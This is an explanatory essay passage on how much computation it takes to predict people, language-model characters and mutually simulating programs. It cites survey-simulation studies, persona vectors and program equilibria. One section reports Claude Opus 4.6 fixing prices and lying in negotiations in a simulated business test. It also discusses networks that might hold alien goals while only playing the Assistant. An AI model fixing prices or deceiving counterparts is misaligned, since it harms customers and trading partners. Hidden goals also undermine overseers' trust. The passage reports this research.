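An earlier version of the study led to a widely quoted figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the model's accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers it got right, and that demographic details alone reached about 70% on the same scale. Such percentages are high partly because many survey questions have a popular answer. The interview provides half of the possible improvement over demographic details, which is still a lot for a transcript of about 6,500 words.

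Reading that transcript takes little computation. The transcript is about 8,700 tokens long, so the smaller model, with 27 billion weights, needs roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations to read it. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the speaker's brain performed about 15,000 times as many during the interview. The model can also store the results and reuse them for every question. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

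Park and colleagues found that the interview transcript contains the answer to about one question in ten and provides a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. A predictor can use the transcript in either way without running anything like a copy of the person interviewed.

The method did worse when people made decisions with money at stake. In five economic games, the simulations' average error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they used demographic details and 0.29 when they used interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people repeating the games differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players were too rational. In the survey, the simulations also varied less than real people, and in five social science experiments they exaggerated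 the effects, typically by a factor of about five. Knowing what people say about themselves may not be enough to predict how they weigh their own interests against others'.

Predicting groups can take even less computation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop. On the kinds of question it was built for, it got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, against 82.9% and 80.9% for two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. But on new questions, its estimates of the share of people giving each answer were off by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 for the larger models.

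The time hierarchy theorem rules out a single shortcut that predicts every program, but most survey answers are regular enough to predict with a shortcut. The behavior of an opponent planning a trap may not be that regular, and the smallest circuit that predicts it may have to include the opponent's planning.

### Characters inside a language model

A language model has to predict many people, often several at once. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who must understand the characters in a story. In one of the paper's examples, a model continues a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David turns out to want the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

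Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the view that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines how models with 14 to 405 billion weights track who believes what. Suppose Anna fills a cup with tea and Ben fills a jar with milk, and neither can see the other. At the word "milk", the network stores a code that links the second character, the second object and the second drink. When asked what Ben believes is in the jar, the network uses attention to find the code for that pair and retrieve "second drink". Another lookup then turns "second drink" into "milk", so the process is closer to retrieving a stored record than to simulating Ben's mind.

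Personality also has a compact representation. Chen and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found directions in a network's internal numbers for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Adding one of these "persona vectors" makes the model show the trait. *The Assistant Axis* reports a direction that measures how strongly a model is in its default Assistant character. Pushing the model away from the Assistant end makes it more likely to identify as something else. Its position along this direction also predicts when it will slip into bizarre or harmful behaviour. In the 70-billion-weight example, adding such a vector at all 80 layers would take about 655,000 additions, or 0.0005% of a forward pass.

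Adding a second character to a story takes a language model very little extra arithmetic. If the story introduces the character in 200 tokens, the model processes those tokens once, and attending to them afterwards adds about 0.4% to the computation for each new token. By contrast, emulating a second brain would double the computation. The characters do share the model's width and layers, so a pass that works out several people's plans has less capacity for each. If the model reasons about each character in writing, the number of tokens grows with the number of characters.

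Whether a predicted character is an agent or only a description of one depends on what the network computes. If a model predicts that an angry customer will complain by using a stored association, without comparing the customer's options, it is using only a description. But if the network works out which action would best achieve the character's goal, and the character's next words depend on the result, it is running a simulated agent, even if the character is fictional.

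The distinction between a character and the network simulating it matters less once the character can act. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a simulated business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If such a system ran a real business, its customers would lose money whether the pursuit of profit belonged to the Assistant character or to the network behind it.

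Developers would like to know whether goals belong to the network or to a character it plays, because they can shape a character with suitable training examples. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, the network could have a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character earns more reward.

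Their evidence does not settle the question. Without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a data file, which is what a pure text predictor might do. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, it favoured the result that would give the Assistant a task it preferred. In one case it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the model typically gave each about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing.

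Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the network can already simulate, because this takes fewer changes than building a new agent. If they are right, a penalty on computation would do little to prevent training from producing a character with bad goals, since the network can simulate one as easily as a helpful character.

### Agents that predict each other

An agent is harder to predict when it is also predicting its predictor. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the version for computer programs, each program can read the other's code before choosing.

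A natural strategy is to run the other program and copy its choice. If both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Suppose program A does a steps of its own work and then waits for B, while B does b steps and then waits for A. Their total times must satisfy

T_A = a + T_B and T_B = b + T_A,

so T_A = a + b + T_A, which no finite time can satisfy. A faster computer doesn't help.

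Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed a fix in 2019. As described in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, each program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the chain of simulations must end because at some level a program will cooperate outright. Each program above it then copies that cooperation in turn.

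Let N be the expected number of runs in a chain. The first program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same expected length. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, an average of 20 programs run, including the outermost one. Half of all chains end within 14 runs, and 99% within 90.

A program that always defects would average 1.2 points against this strategy instead of 3, because it would earn 5 points in the 5% of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 point otherwise. With these payoffs, ε can be as high as one third before any other strategy does better, so an average of three runs is enough. If defecting against a cooperator earned more points, ε would have to be smaller and the chains would be longer.

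The calculation assumes that every level runs at the same speed. If each program interprets the next one and slows it down by a factor k, the slowdowns multiply, so a program ten levels down takes k¹⁰ times as long. The expected total time is finite only if (1 − ε)k is less than 1. With ε = 0.05, a slowdown of 5.3% per level is enough to make the expected time infinite, although every chain still ends. Running the other program directly, rather than through an interpreter, avoids this problem.

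Adding players causes a similar explosion. If each program has two opponents and simulates each with probability 1 − ε, it starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the result a "hydra". With ε = 0.05, each level has on average 1.9 times as many simulations as the one before, or about 613 at the tenth level. The expected total is finite only if ε is above one half. Oesterheld also discusses programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. They search for a proof instead of running nested simulations, and Oesterheld shows that they can cooperate with the programs that simulate.

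The computation needed for reasoning of the form "I think that you think" can grow only linearly with the number of levels. Suppose two agents choose at the same moment from ten possible actions. The simplest agent follows a habit. An agent one level up compares its ten actions against that habit, an agent two levels up compares its ten against the level-one agent's choice, and so on. Each level adds ten comparisons, so five levels above the habit take 50.

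If the agents take turns responding to each other, every action needs its own prediction of the response. With ten possible actions per turn, looking two levels ahead requires 10² = 100 cases, and looking five levels ahead requires 10⁵, or 100,000. An agent can avoid most of this work by stopping after two levels and using a stored estimate of how each case will turn out, as chess programs do at the end of their search.
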